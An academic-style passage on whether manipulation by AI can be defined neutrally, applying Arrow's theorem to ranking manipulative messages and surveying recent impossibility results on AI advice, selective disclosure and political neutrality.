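- **Harm:** frightening story, selected facts, false deadline.

These rankings are plausible enough. The smoker can't see the undisclosed fee, the deadline puts the most pressure on her, and the story may give her nightmares, while the deadline only makes her hurry for one evening. By two criteria to one, the selected facts are worse than the deadline, the deadline is worse than the story, and the story is worse than the selected facts. Majority voting among the criteria therefore produces a cycle, and Arrow's theorem implies that every other rule for combining rankings has some comparable fault.

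A definition of manipulation could avoid Arrow's theorem in several ways. If it only has to answer yes or no, it doesn't need a ranking. The criteria might also never produce the combinations that cause a problem in practice. Or one could measure covertness, pressure and harm on a common scale and add them up, since the theorem covers only rules that ignore how large the differences are. But someone would then have to decide how much covertness is as bad as a given amount of harm, and a libertarian and a public-health official may well decide differently. The theorem doesn't rule out a neutral ranking, but it shows that ranking messages by several criteria takes more information than their order on each, and that information will often be a value judgement.

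### Recent theorems

No published theorem appears to show that the usual criteria for manipulation are incompatible, or that manipulation cannot be defined neutrally. Brcic and Yampolskiy list dozens of impossibility results relevant to AI, but none concerns definitions of manipulation. Several newer results sound relevant but address other questions.

Some impossibility theorems are about trade-offs in what AI systems can do. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an AI system gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can read. They prove a limit on how much such advice can help the defender while it remains public. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) is closer in form to the fairness theorem. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI system cannot be maximally helpful, well calibrated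 and fully autonomous at once, though it can be well calibrated and fully autonomous if it gives up some helpfulness. Autonomy here means the system's own freedom to act, not that of the people it influences.

Other theorems concern what a persuader can achieve with true information, which bears more directly on the chatbot's selected facts. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a sender who chooses which variables to disclose to someone who understands that the sender may be selective. If *y* causes *x*, the sender can never persuade such a person that *x* causes *y*. *Identification Design* (2025), however, describes conditions under which someone who chooses which statistics to publish can bring about any action they like, whatever the truth is. Whenever this is possible, withholding at most one of the independent statistics is enough. A company in that position could publish almost everything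 and still determine what its customers do. Both theorems are about what selective disclosure can achieve, not which disclosures are legitimate, so a company and its critics could accept both proofs and still disagree about whether it has manipulated anyone.

Finally, some claims of impossibility rest on argument instead of proof. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. The argument is persuasive, but it has no formal criteria or special cases, and one can reject it by using "neutral" in a weaker sense. The paper also suggests how developers might approximate neutrality. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the model of Bob's changing preferences, think alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count. They too have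 a modest aim, which is to find responsible ways to govern influence without a theoretical guarantee of neutrality.
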